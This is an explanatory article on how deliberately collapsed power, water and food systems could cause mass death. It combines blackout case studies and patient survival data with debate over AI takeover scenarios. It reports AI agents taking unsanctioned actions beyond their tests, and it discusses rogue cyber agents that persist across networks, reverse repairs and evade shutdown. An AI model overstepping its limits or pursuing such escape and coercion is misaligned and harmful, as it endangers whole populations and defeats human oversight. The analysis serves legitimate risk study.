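# Mass death from deliberately collapsed power, food and water systems

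## How power, water and food supply depend on one another

An infrastructure collapse is the loss of power, water or food supply over a wide area for longer than stocks and backups last. Storms, wars and equipment faults have caused regional collapses, but none has been both worldwide and lasting. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in collapse because a hostile AI system might need no new weapon if it could cut off essential supplies and keep them cut off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists dependence on critical infrastructure among the broad pathways from AI to catastrophe. The main questions are whether such a system could kill very large numbers of people by stopping supplies alone and, if so, whether anyone would survive.

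Electricity keeps only some people alive directly, mainly patients who depend on machines. Everyone else depends on it indirectly, for running water, food and hospital care. So most deaths from the collapse of these systems are indirect, caused by lost services (for example, through untreated illness or bad water) rather than by violence or injury. Indirect deaths are hard to count individually because doctors usually record the illness and not the power cut that led to it. Researchers therefore often count excess deaths, which are the deaths in a period minus the number expected without the event. If a city normally has 100 deaths a week and has 160 in a week of blackout, the excess is 60. The blackout may not have caused all 60, because a heatwave could have arrived in the same week.

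### A city without electricity

Lancaster, in north-west England, experienced this briefly in 2015. On the night of 5 December, flood water threatened the city's main substation, and the people on site switched it off. About 61,000 properties lost power, and much of the city had no electricity for around 30 hours. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) draws on a workshop three months later where residents, officials and engineers shared their experiences.

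Most mobile phone coverage failed within an hour, because the masts run on mains power and few have batteries that last more than an hour or two. Card payments and most cash machines stopped working, and some shops gave food away because they could not take payment. Petrol stations could not sell fuel because their pumps are electric. Gas still reached the houses, but most had no heating because the boilers' controls and circulating pumps need electricity.

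Most of Lancaster still had tap water because two large reservoirs 100 metres above the city hold enough for many days, and the pumps that refill them were outside the blackout area. Some people in blocks of flats had neither tap water nor a flushing toilet, since those buildings need their own booster pumps. A town that relied on water towers, which store far less, would have run out of water sooner.

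For longer power cuts, the best guide is *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 study for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues. It examines a hypothetical power cut lasting at least two weeks across several German states. Its timings are informed estimates because there was no such event to observe.

In their account, the water supply fails early in a power cut. Pumps raise water from the ground, move it through treatment and push it along the mains, and most of the storage and backup power in the German system covers only a few hours. After that, water flows only by gravity, so less arrives and high districts get none. The sewage system also fails, partly because there is too little water to carry the waste along, so solids settle and block the sewers. Many of the pumps that lift sewage have no backup power. Treatment plants generally do, but once that runs out, operators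 have to release untreated sewage into rivers, from which people without tap water may by then be drinking. The water shortage also hampers firefighters while households are cooking and lighting rooms with open flames.

Food processing often stops as soon as the power fails. Retail warehouses hold large stocks, but much of the food is frozen or chilled, and only a few warehouses can power themselves for more than two days. Shops empty within days. Livestock farms generally have enough fuel to run their emergency generators for about 24 hours. Once it runs out, workers cannot feed, water and ventilate sheds of several thousand pigs or chickens by hand.

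Deliveries might make up some of this. Germany keeps large legal reserves of petrol and diesel, mostly in above-ground tanks from which tankers can fill by gravity. But according to the German study, it is hard to get this fuel to the right generators, because roads are blocked, telephones are dead and no one has a full picture of who needs what. Food deliveries have the same problem, because staff at headquarters, warehouses and branches cannot tell one another what they have. Meanwhile, many of the banks that stayed open at first close after a few days, and cash runs short.

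Hospitals can keep running longer than most services when the power fails. Lancaster's hospital had twice the generating capacity it could use and fuel for 14 days, so it should have been able to carry on as normal. But doctors' surgeries and pharmacies were hard to reach, so people came to the emergency department for repeat prescriptions, for help with home dialysis, and to ask how to heat baked beans. Petermann and colleagues expect health care to decline markedly after 24 hours. By the end of the first week, they expect a general breakdown in medical care and drug supply that local and regional resources could not overcome without goods and staff from elsewhere.

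The Lancaster case and the German study both cover too short a period to show effects on the harvest. Modern farms buy industrial inputs (fertilizer, fuel, pesticides, machinery and pumped water). Much of the fertilizer is synthetic nitrogen, made from ammonia, which factories produce from air and, usually, natural gas. A two-week blackout might spoil a great deal of stored food while hardly affecting crops in the field, but one that lasted through a planting season would also reduce the following year's food supply.

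### Failures that come back to the power supply

Much of what depends on electricity recovers once the grid is repaired, but the grid also depends on other systems, which complicates recovery. According to *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025), water systems relied on the return of power for 89% of their recovery, telecommunications for 93% and hospitals for 77%. The same review describes a simulation in which blackouts from hurricanes cut the resilience of drinking-water systems by nearly half.

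The power supply also depends on other systems. Gas networks bring fuel to power stations, and water networks supply cooling. Repair crews need passable roads and fuel for their vehicles. Operators monitor and control the grid through communication networks that need power themselves, which is why *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) treats power and communications as especially interdependent. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), the US federal emergency agency's plan for long blackouts, also lists finance among the systems that the energy sector both supports and relies on.

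In a short blackout, these mutual dependencies hardly matter because batteries and full fuel tanks cover the gap. In a long one, the backups run out before the repair is finished. Operators can no longer monitor parts of the network, and crews become hard to direct and then hard to refuel. A repair that would have taken two days takes longer, and more backups run out in the meantime.

A site with its own generator can still lose power when the grid fails. Lancaster's university owns a 2-megawatt wind turbine and a power plant of the same size, and that weekend was windy. Both shut down with the grid because the campus network was not built to run without it.

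A diagram of these links still can't reliably predict how failures will spread. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction* warns that models can mislead if they include only the connections between parts, because failures also spread through the way the systems operate. People also improvise, as in Lancaster, where the bus depot had kept some old hand pumps for diesel, so the buses could refuel and run.

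The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, with a rapid "domino effect" on water, communications and transport. It also raises the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the top of its five-point scale, after analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected.

### How long a person lasts

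A healthy adult who takes neither food nor fluids dies in about a week, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of medical care during a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. The same study reports that people of normal weight who drink but do not eat survive for two to three months on average. They live much longer because the body can live off its own fat but has no comparable reserve of water. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction*, a review of fasting research by Lucchin, Cimmino and colleagues (2026), describes the body's switch from sugar to ketones, a fuel the liver makes from fat. The body uses ketones steadily after three to seven days without food and adapts to them fully in about two to four weeks.

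Hunger strikers can usually rest, but people in a collapse may be carrying water, walking long distances or trying to keep warm, and many of them are old, very young or already ill.

Both figures are also for people who get nothing at all, which would probably be uncommon. When a city's taps run dry, people near a river will drink from it and risk disease. Someone on a third of a normal ration can last much longer than someone with no food, though they will be weaker and more open to infection. Planners can use the clinical figures to judge how soon help must reach people who are completely cut off, but the figures are little help in estimating how many people that would be.

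### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki complain that public debate groups very different outcomes under one heading. Three of these outcomes matter for the questions at the start.

Mass death means that very many people die who would otherwise have lived, though there is no agreed threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse of civilization as a large and persistent loss of the organisation, technology, economic capacity and institutions that sustain today's global civilization. Such a collapse may last for generations and still be recoverable. Extinction means that no humans are left.

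Mass death does not necessarily lead to the collapse of civilization, nor collapse to extinction. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without causing any civilization to collapse. A catastrophe that killed billions would still fall short of extinction if anybody survived it. Sienicki and Sienicki reason that people live scattered across the world and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecks global institutions needs some additional mechanism to reach everyone who is left. A family with its own well and crops, for example, can still eat and drink when a distant grid fails.

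This argument is about the burden of proof. It means that we cannot tell from a high death toll alone, however well established, whether anyone would survive. That depends on who could already live without the supplies and whether they would face other threats. The argument does not show that extinction from lost supplies is impossible, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate its probability.

### Four conditions that decide the toll

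How many people die depends on the area affected, the duration, the amount of outside help, and whether someone keeps undoing the repairs.

The size of the affected area comes first because it limits so much else. When Lancaster lost power, the blackout was small enough that surrounding areas could support the city. Trains could still run through the city because their power came from feeders outside the blackout, and the local radio station sent a reporter home to Heysham, which still had electricity, to read the news online and phone it in. The UK government warns that the standard response may not cope with a water failure that affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts weeks or months. It says officials may then consider moving people to places with water, which is possible only if such places exist.

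FEMA counts any outage over 72 hours as long-term, but that is short compared with the scenarios in question. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and the Midwest left over 50 million people without power for up to four days. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, 99% of the 8.5 million customers who had lost power got it back within two weeks. Louisiana needed about six weeks to restore power after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Petermann and colleagues seem to have overlooked that outage when they wrote that recent blackouts in Europe and North America had lasted a week at most. No one has had to repair a wrecked national grid, which could take far longer.

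Outside help means food, fuel, medicine, repair crews or refuge from places that the collapse has not reached, so none would be available in a worldwide collapse. Lancaster got 75 large generators, some from as far away as Northern Ireland, and they reconnected 22,000 customers on the first day. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, if another town had lost power a couple of days earlier, the generators would probably have gone there, and many people in Lancaster would have had no electricity for three or four days. When Hurricane Maria left 3.7 million Puerto Ricans without power in 2017, FEMA flew in food and water in the longest-running air mission in its history.

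The three conditions also affect one another, because a wider collapse leaves fewer places that can send help, and less help makes the outage longer.

Repairs can also be undone. In Lancaster, power began to return at 4.28 on the Monday morning, but at 3.56 that afternoon equipment that the flood had soaked failed and most of the city went dark again. In June 2012, after a derecho (a long, fast-moving band of thunderstorms) cut power to 4.2 million customers in the United States, fresh storms on the second day of repairs caused new outages and delayed the work, though everyone had power again within a week. Accidental setbacks like these eventually stop, but a hostile party could wait for each repair and reverse it. Natural disasters are therefore a poor guide to deliberate collapse, and wars are a closer comparison.

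No recorded event has combined all four conditions at their worst, so the evidence comes from several kinds of sources, each incomplete. Clinical records show how fast particular patients die without treatment, but not how many people would lose it. Deaths after blackouts have been counted directly, but in places where help was on its way. Surveys from wars cover repeated damage to power and water, but the deaths it causes are hard to separate from those caused by bombs and displacement. Famines provide the largest death tolls, mostly from farming societies that never had a power grid. Farm trials can isolate the effect of missing fertilizer, but only on a few fields and with everything else still working. Only models cover the whole world for years on end, and their results depend on what the modellers assume the survivors would do.

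## Arguments about whether an AI could kill this way

Several authors have argued over whether AI could defeat humanity or wipe it out. Most considered other means and mention lost power and water only in passing. Their arguments still apply to infrastructure collapse, but each covers only some of the steps between a cyberattack and mass death.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide a disaster into four stages. It has to start, it has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and then recovery has to fail too. They argue that each stage needs its own explanation, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others. A collapse of supplies starts when an AI cuts off power, water or food somewhere, and it spreads when the loss reaches a whole country or many. Attempts to stop it fail if crews cannot restore supplies before stocks run out, or if the AI keeps undoing their work. Recovery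 fails if the survivors never rebuild.

An argument for mass death needs only the first three steps, while an argument for extinction also needs the fourth and a mechanism for reaching people who never relied on the lost supplies. The two sides often argue about different claims, since the optimists mostly deny extinction and the pessimists mostly assert something less severe.

### The case that it could

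*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues most directly that AI could kill this way. It says that AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive, and that such attacks can destroy power grids and water systems, which could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on them. It cites a 2015 attack in Ukraine, in which a Russian military unit hacked into the grid and left more than 200,000 people without power for several hours.

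That is good evidence that attackers can cause a blackout, but power returned within hours, which is evidence against the damage being hard to repair. The "billions" is the number of people exposed to the danger, not the number who would die. Hendrycks and colleagues also left open whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and thought that perhaps only states had the skill to physically damage infrastructure.

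*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for offering only a conjecture about how an AI outside human control would do damage on this scale. Dubber and Lazar's own account begins with military cyber agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely by themselves. States have a reason to build them because threatening to shut off an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful means of coercion. A small state might also want one as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, set to retaliate even if the government has been destroyed. Dubber and Lazar expect states to rush these agents into service before testing them fully, which makes it more likely that one escapes control. None of this requires superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at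 almost everything.

Dubber and Lazar's argument about persistence matters most for the death toll. A rogue drone stops when it runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software has no such limit. They think copies of a rogue agent could survive in so many places that removing them might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. If they are right, such an agent could reverse each repair, which no storm can do.

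Dubber and Lazar consider three objections. The first is that unsupervised systems tend to be brittle. They concede that this can't be dismissed, but they think computer networks are more orderly than a battlefield. The second is that defenders might notice the agent, but thieves have taken huge amounts of data from large organisations without anyone noticing in time. The third is that a treaty might ban such agents, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and code, unlike uranium, can be leaked. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest part of such an agent.

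Dubber and Lazar recommend that operators be able to run water and power systems by hand, with records and communications that don't depend on networked computers. Where operators can do that, an agent that exists only as software can't easily keep supplies off for months. Dubber and Lazar say that existing infrastructure often lacks this capacity, mainly because of its cost. Lancaster's bus depot had it by luck, because its old hand pumps had survived.

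Holden Karnofsky makes a broader argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AIs would win if they attacked, not why they would attack. By defeat he means that humans could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. His argument doesn't assume superintelligence and relies instead on the number of AIs that could be run. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first system with human-level skills could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more.

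Karnofsky answers the objection that these AIs would have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit people and operate machines remotely. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about those humans and should worry about the AIs for the same reason. He also expects a large population of AIs to get around attempts to switch off their servers by finding hardware that is safe from shutdown, for example with the help of human allies.

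Karnofsky's argument is not specifically about infrastructure collapse, but hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers could disrupt many systems at once and might outlast the people trying to repair them. He assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons they might do so for later posts. His "defeat" could also involve few deaths, if the AIs contained people instead of killing them.

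### What AI systems can do in 2026

Dubber and Lazar's claim that an attack would not need superintelligence looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on simulated networks. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help, although the testers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

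AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone is doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. In mid-2026 it judged that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Restricting access to one company's model therefore delays wide access to similar capabilities by only a matter of months.

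Several things make the December result a poor forecast for power grids. Zero Energy is a corporate network, despite its name. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had acknowledged in July that its simulations lacked the active defenders of a well-protected real network. Breaking into a company's computers is also very different from keeping a country without power for months while thousands of engineers try to restore it. The tests provide evidence about whether an AI could start such an attack, but very little about whether it could stop the engineers from repairing the damage.

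Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still takes the results seriously, and responded with a post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A few weeks earlier, in *Cyber chief* (2026), it had warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But the agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, though it is highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. That is mildly reassuring about mass death, because attackers who want a ransom need victims who can pay and systems that can be restored.

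AI systems may also act in ways nobody asked for. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Overstepping the limits of a test is very different from trying to starve a population, but it means an attack can begin without a person ordering it.

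### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 led some people to wonder whether a deliberate collapse had already begun. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the failures for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had trouble.

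The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other bad actors had caused them. The companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. A cyberattack did hit an unclassified CIA system in the same period, but it was a separate incident and it was unclear who was responsible.

AI seems to have played an indirect part in one case. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said these fixes had stopped some NSA systems from restarting properly, but the NSA cited scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft said AI had nothing to do with its outage.

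These events show how widely one fault can spread when many people rely on the same company, since a defect in a single Microsoft network fix disrupted work around the world. But they are not evidence that an AI can cause a collapse. None of them cut off electricity, water or food. The faults were also accidental and nobody was trying to bring them back, so engineers could repair them in the ordinary way.

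### The case that it could not kill everyone

The best-known sceptical study comes from RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

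RAND's team set out to test the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed" to be wiped out, so it is a mistake to quote that phrase as their finding. The hypothesis only partly held up. The team concluded that even the whole world's nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction through pathogens or through extreme, deliberate heating of the planet. They thought either would be immensely hard to bring about.

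RAND did not examine infrastructure collapse. Vermeer explains that the team wanted only scenarios that end in human extinction, and that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". He notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The same arithmetic applies to deaths from hunger and thirst. Dispersal probably protects people better against lost supplies than against disease, because an infection can reach even villages that don't depend on electricity.

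The study is much less reassuring about mass death. According to The Sociable's summary, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, an AI with enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions could still cause considerable devastation. Another RAND group, Somani, Friedman and colleagues, war
 in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that failures of future AI models could widely disrupt essential services. They add that attempts at containment may come too late if a system has already gained control of significant resources.

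Vermeer's team also identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

They conclude that the attempt fails if any one of these is missing. Causing mass death would require less than causing extinction. An AI could kill a great many people without aiming at extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic harm does not require hostility. The AI also would not have to outlast human society, because most of the deaths might come before its own support gave out. It would still need control over physical systems, in this case the power, water and food supply.

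The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. It saw no reason why a future AI would confine itself to three methods, and it doubted that researchers could predict the plans of an AI much cleverer than they are. It also pointed out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

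This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes RAND's study as a general reassurance about AI, but it doesn't refute the study, which was about whether particular methods could kill everybody. If the Observatory is right about how power changes hands, an AI that could cut off supplies might have little need to do it for long. A short blackout and a credible threat of another could be enough, as Dubber and Lazar suppose when they describe infrastructure attacks as a tool of coercion. A short blackout would kill far fewer people than a lasting collapse, but the AI would then decide what happened to the survivors.

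In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about extinction risks, points out that an AI needs a constant supply of electricity and humans do not. An AI that destroyed the grid would therefore endanger itself, which makes this a bigger problem for attacks on infrastructure than for any other means of killing. People could also attack the AI's data centres while it ran in only a few. To do without humanity, the AI would first need its own machines to generate power, make chips and carry out repairs. Turchin thinks people would probably notice an ordinary robotic economy of this kind and attack it before it was finished.

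An AI that depends on human industry might still cause a collapse if it did not act to preserve itself, and Turchin grants that one could kill everybody, and itself, without any robots. Or it might spare the power stations that supply its own hardware while cutting off everyone else. That may be hard, since power stations rely on other systems too, and Lancaster's university lost power despite having its own supply. Sparing a whole region would be easier, but the region's food, engineers and spare parts might reach the people who had been cut off. An AI that still depends on human industry therefore has a strong reason not to cause a worldwide collapse, but much less reason to avoid a national one somewhere else.

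### How many would die

Even if both sides agreed that some AI could black out a large country and defeat every repair for three months, they could still disagree about whether 1% of the population would die or half of it. Dubber and Lazar's definition of a catastrophe begins at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. Hendrycks and colleagues write of danger to billions. Those figures differ by a factor of many thousands, and reasoning about what an AI could do will not close the gap. The death toll depends on how long dialysis patients survive without treatment, what people drink when the taps are dry, and how much food is left locally when the lorries stop.

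## How long patients survive without power or supplies

The first people to die in an infrastructure collapse would probably be patients who cannot live without a machine or regular medication. Doctors know fairly well how long such patients survive without treatment, because some stop it by choice and others lose it in wars and blackouts.

### Ventilators, oxygen and intensive care

People who need help to breathe have the least time. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs, and an oxygen concentrator extracts oxygen from room air. Many people use these machines at home, where the only backup is often a battery. In WHYY's *How to prepare for power outages*, the mother of a 13-year-old boy who cannot breathe in his sleep says his ventilator's battery lasts about four hours. The batteries in most medical devices run out after about eight hours.

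A backup that copes with ordinary power cuts may be of little use in a collapse. *Assessment of a storage system to deliver uninterrupted therapeutic oxygen* reports 1,284 power cuts at a Ugandan hospital over 75 days of monitoring. About 98% of them lasted less than 100 minutes, but the few that lasted more than 400 minutes made up over 85% of the time without power.

Patients in intensive care depend on the hospital's generator and on fuel deliveries. Many hospitals are much worse prepared than Lancaster's was. A survey of 40 large Venezuelan hospitals in the winter of 2018–19 found that only 55% of their generators worked, according to Notife's *El mortal apagón en un hospital de Caracas*. When the whole country lost power in March 2019, a woman with a severe infection died after her respirator stopped. Manila Bulletin's *Chaos as machines fail, patients die, in Venezuela blackout* (2019)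 also describes relatives trying to move patients in the dark to clinics with better generators.

The best national count of people who depend on powered equipment comes from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. More than 4.5 million Medicare patients rely on such equipment or on certain care services (Finne, *HHS emPOWER Program*, 2025). Far fewer would die in a blackout, because the equipment includes electric beds, wheelchairs and scooters (HHS, *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography*). The services include home nursing and outpatient dialysis. An earlier count of equipment users alone was 2.7 million (ASTHO, *When the Power Fails*, 2021). Both counts leave out patients who have only private insurance.

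Rescuers would also have to find these people. In a 2013 trial, officials used insurance claims to identify 611 people in New Orleans with an oxygen concentrator or a ventilator. Only 15 of them were on the city's emergency register, and 8 were on the electricity company's.

Most of these patients survive a short, local power cut because they can go somewhere that has electricity. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, which covers Medicare patients in 2018, estimates that emergency respiratory admissions rose 2.5% on the day of an outage lasting eight hours or more, and 6.7% when the outage affected at least 5% of a county's customers. In a longer and wider outage, people may be unable to use ventilators at home for months, as Puerto Rico residents described after Hurricane Maria in *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living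 with non-communicable disease*.

### Dialysis

Healthy kidneys remove waste, acid, potassium and surplus water from the blood. When they fail, dialysis can replace this function. Most patients have haemodialysis, in which a machine pumps their blood through a filter, usually three times a week. Others have peritoneal dialysis, which uses fluid in the abdomen and which they can do at home.

*Dialysis Service in the Embattled Tigray Region of Ethiopia* (Berhe, Ross and colleagues, 2022) lists the problems that bring untreated patients to hospital. Waste products cause vomiting, exhaustion and confusion. Excess fluid collects in the lungs, the blood becomes acidic, and potassium rises to levels that can stop the heart.

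So and Li (2024), in *Prognostication After Dialysis Withdrawal*, studied 239 Australian patients who died after stopping treatment. Haemodialysis patients lived for a median of six days after their last session, with 37% still alive after a week and 13% after two weeks. Peritoneal dialysis patients lived for a median of four days. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology on the refusal* reports similar results from a much larger study of 259,343 dialysis patients. Those who stopped lived for a median of seven days, and 4.4% lived for more than 30.

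People cut off by a blackout might live somewhat longer than So and Li's haemodialysis patients, half of whom were 76 or older. Many of those patients stopped because they were already dying of something else, and those who stopped for psychosocial reasons lived for a median of 8.5 days. Patients who still passed some urine also lived longer, and *A review of supportive care for older people* mentions survival of up to 48 days in people with some kidney function left. So and Li's figures leave out anyone who managed to live without dialysis, because they counted only patients who died of stopping it.

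The number of dialysis patients worldwide is uncertain. Berhe and colleagues cite a survey of 126 countries in which the median country had 298 haemodialysis patients per million people. At that rate, the world would have about 2.4 million haemodialysis patients. The true number may well be higher, because the median doesn't reflect how far above it the highest national rates are.

These survival times apply to patients who get no dialysis at all, but hospitals that run short usually ration it. Berhe and colleagues describe how the only dialysis centre for 9 million people in and around Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, coped when a wartime blockade stopped its supplies. Staff cut sessions from twice a week to once a week or even once a fortnight, and used disposable filters six to eight times. They also improvised peritoneal dialysis for three patients, two of whom survived. Deaths rose from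 28 of the centre's 110 patients in 2020 to 43 of 81 in 2021. Staff lost track of another 11 in 2021, so the true toll may be higher. Many of these patients would have died within two weeks without any dialysis, so even very poor treatment prolonged their lives.

### Insulin

Insulin lets the body's cells take in sugar from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some, but their bodies respond to it poorly. Without insulin, the liver makes ketones, a fuel the body uses during starvation, much faster than the body can use them. The blood becomes acidic, and the patient falls into a coma and dies.

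Before doctors first treated patients with insulin in 1922, people who developed diabetes under the age of 30 lived for an average of 1.4 years afterwards, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Relative Risk of Mortality for Type 1 Diabetes*. In the last few years before insulin, the main treatment was to feed patients so little that their blood sugar fell (Mazur, 2011, *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?*). Elizabeth Hughes, who became diabetic in 1919 at the age of 11, survived on this diet for about three years, by which time she weighed 45 pounds (20 kg). She then received insulin and lived to 73.

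The 1.4-year survival figure doesn't apply to today's patients in general, because the patients in those records had only just fallen ill, when most people still make a little insulin. Someone who has had type 1 diabetes for ten years usually makes almost none, and can become dangerously ill within a day or two of the last dose. Death may follow within days. How long such a person lives therefore depends mostly on how much insulin is left. A broken fridge is a smaller problem, since WHYY's experts say insulin is probably fine at room temperature if it stays below 86°F (30°C).

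Even a small, irregular supply of insulin can greatly prolong survival. In *Global type 1 diabetes prevalence, incidence, and mortality estimates 2025*, Ogle, Wang and colleagues estimated that a 10-year-old diagnosed in 2025 could expect to live another 66 years in the best of 202 countries and territories, and only six in the worst. The lowest figures are rough because they had no data from 119 countries, but six years is still far longer than a child would live with no insulin.

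About 9.5 million people had type 1 diabetes in 2025, 1.8 million of them under 20, according to *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes*. A newer model gives a lower total because it assumes that fewer patients survive in poor countries and at older ages (Nutrition Insight, *Researchers estimate global type 1 diabetes rates to rise 29% by 2049*). Type 2 is far more common. *Magnesium and Diabetes* gives a total of 589 million adults with diabetes, more than 90% of whom have type 2. Some people with type 2 also need insulin, but most would decline over months or years. At first, food shortages might even help some who are overweight, since eating less is good for them.

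### Venezuela's blackout of March 2019

Venezuela lost power nationwide on Thursday 7 March 2019, and outages continued on and off until 13 March. Codevida, a Venezuelan health-rights group, reported that weekend that 15 people had died for lack of dialysis. A week after the blackout began, Caracas Chronicles' *The Price Tag of the Blackout* (2019) put Codevida's count at 19. By 22 March the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR, 2019) had reports from civil society groups of 20 such deaths. The government said that nobody had died in public hospitals and that generators had powered the dialysis machines.

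Codevida's director and medical staff looked for deaths by visiting hospitals and dialysis units, according to WLRN (2019). Many telephones were not working, so they could easily have missed some deaths. They may also have counted deaths that the blackout did not cause. Capital FM's *Lights go out on Venezuela's kidney patients* (2019) describes an artist who died on the Sunday after eight days without dialysis, so his last session must have been several days before the power failed. Kidney patients had been dying from shortages of dialysis supplies since 2017, according to a UN statement in Provea's *Human Rights Council, 42nd Session*.

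The UN human rights office's *Human rights in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019) reports 40 patient deaths from that month's outages. This total is based on one interview and one newsletter, and it does not separate dialysis patients from others. An estimate of about 20 dialysis deaths is therefore plausible but not firm.

It is unclear how many dialysis patients were at risk in Venezuela's 2019 blackout. Codevida first said that more than 10,200 people depended on dialysis, according to BSS's *15 dialysis patients die in Venezuela’s blackout* (2019), but Capital FM reports the group's figure as 3,000. Reuters' *Venezuela dialysis patients face uncertain fate after power cuts* gives 11,000, which makes the higher number more likely.

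So and Li's results suggest that if 10,200 people had gone without any dialysis for the whole blackout, around half would have died. Codevida is unlikely to have overlooked thousands of deaths, so most patients must have had some treatment. When power returned to parts of Caracas for short periods, people hurried to the clinics. A man in Táchira state lent his generator so that kidney patients could have dialysis, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Why We Should Be More Concerned than Ever* (2019).

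### Hospital deaths and power cuts in Ghana

Hospitals seldom keep good records of deaths from power cuts. Managers may avoid collecting the data because they fear for their finances and reputation, according to *Health care during electricity failure*. *The effect of power outages on in-facility mortality in healthcare facilities* (2018), one of the few national studies, uses a 2012 survey of health facilities across Ghana. It found that the risk of death in a facility was 43% higher for each day the power was out for more than two hours. For the same number of outages, the risk was lower in rural facilities than in urban ones.

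The Ghanaian study shows that deaths and outages are correlated, but not how many deaths the outages caused, because hospitals with an unreliable supply may also have fewer doctors and drugs. The result is also a poor guide to a long blackout. If the risk rose by 43% every day, it would be about 36 times as high after ten days, which is impossible in any hospital where more than 3% of patients normally die. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found a smaller effect in Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, with deaths about 25% higher within a week in homes that lost power.

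### A worked example for the United States

The table gives estimates of how many patients would be at risk, and when, if the United States, with about 340 million people, lost its power and medical supplies and received no outside help. The type 1 diabetes figure comes from *We Are on the Verge of Breakthrough Cures for Type 1 Diabetes*. The last row uses the world average for type 2 diabetes, so it is probably too low for the United States.

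| Time until serious risk | Group | People | Share of population |
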